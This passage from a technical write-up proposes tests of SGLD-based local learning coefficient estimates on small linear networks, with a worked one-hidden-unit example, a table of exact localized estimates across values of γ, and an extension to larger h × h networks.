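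### A direct test

A small linear network would be enough for such an experiment. Take one input with unit variance, one hidden unit and ten outputs, with incoming weight a, outgoing weights b₁ to b₁₀, a target of zero and unit noise variance. The loss excess is

K = ½ a² (b₁² + … + b₁₀²).

A minimum where a = 1 and every outgoing weight b is zero has an LLC of 5, because the loss is quadratic in ten directions. A minimum where a = 0 and the vector of outgoing weights has length 1 has an LLC of 1/2, because only changes in a raise the loss. The hyperplane a = 0, which contains these more degenerate minima, is at distance 1 from the first minimum. Aoyagi's formula gives a global learning coefficient of 1/2.

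The exact localized estimate at the first minimum is easy to compute. For a fixed a, each outgoing weight is Gaussian with precision ta² + γ. Integrating these weights out leaves a density in a proportional to

(ta² + γ)^(−5) exp( −(γ/2)(a − 1)² ),

and the estimate is the average of 5ta²/(ta² + γ) over this density. The table gives the exact estimates at both minima for t = 10⁴, without sampling noise in the loss.

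| γ | Minimum with LLC 5 | Minimum with LLC 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 1.1 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 3.9 | 0.50 |
| 70 | 4.9 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 4.8 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

At γ = 1, the two estimates are the same although the true LLCs differ by a factor of ten. For γ between about 70 and 300, both estimates are within 4% of the true values. At larger γ, the Gaussian lowers both estimates. The simple threshold for equally good points gives γ of about 83, which is higher than necessary here because the threshold ignores the Gaussian's effect on how far the outgoing weights can spread once a is near zero.

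The experiment would run SGLD from both minima at each γ and compare the results with the LLC and the table. A gap between the table and the LLC comes from the localized posterior, and a gap between the SGLD results and the table comes from the sampler.

Tests must also vary the run length. At γ = 1 and a step size of 10⁻⁵, the sampler drifts from a = 1 towards zero, where the outgoing weights can vary more, and reaches it after roughly 11,000 steps. A run of 1,000 steps would return about 5, the correct LLC, even though the exact localized estimate is 0.50. If the estimate fell towards 0.5 in longer runs, that would show that the short run, not the Gaussian, had kept the first estimate local.

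Changing the starting value of a would test how the required γ depends on distance. Halving the starting value should raise the required γ roughly fourfold. Repeating the experiment with noisy training data would show how much the choice of data set shifts the transition. The earlier loss w⁴(w − 1)(w − 2) could test the case where another basin has lower loss, since its LLC at zero is known to be 1/4.

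The same design extends to larger linear networks. Take a network with two h × h matrices, A and B, and a zero target. At the minima where B is zero and A has rank r, Aoyagi's formula and a change of coordinates give an LLC of 3h²/8 for r up to h/2 and (rh + (h − r)²)/2 for larger r. With h = 100, the network has 20,000 parameters, and the LLC is 3,750 at rank 50, about 4,060 at rank 75, 4,550 at rank 90 and 5,000 at rank 100. These minima all belong to the same loss function, and the tester can set the distances between them by choosing the singular values of A. Furman and Lau say that comparing estimates with true values for nonlinear networks of this size will require new mathematics.
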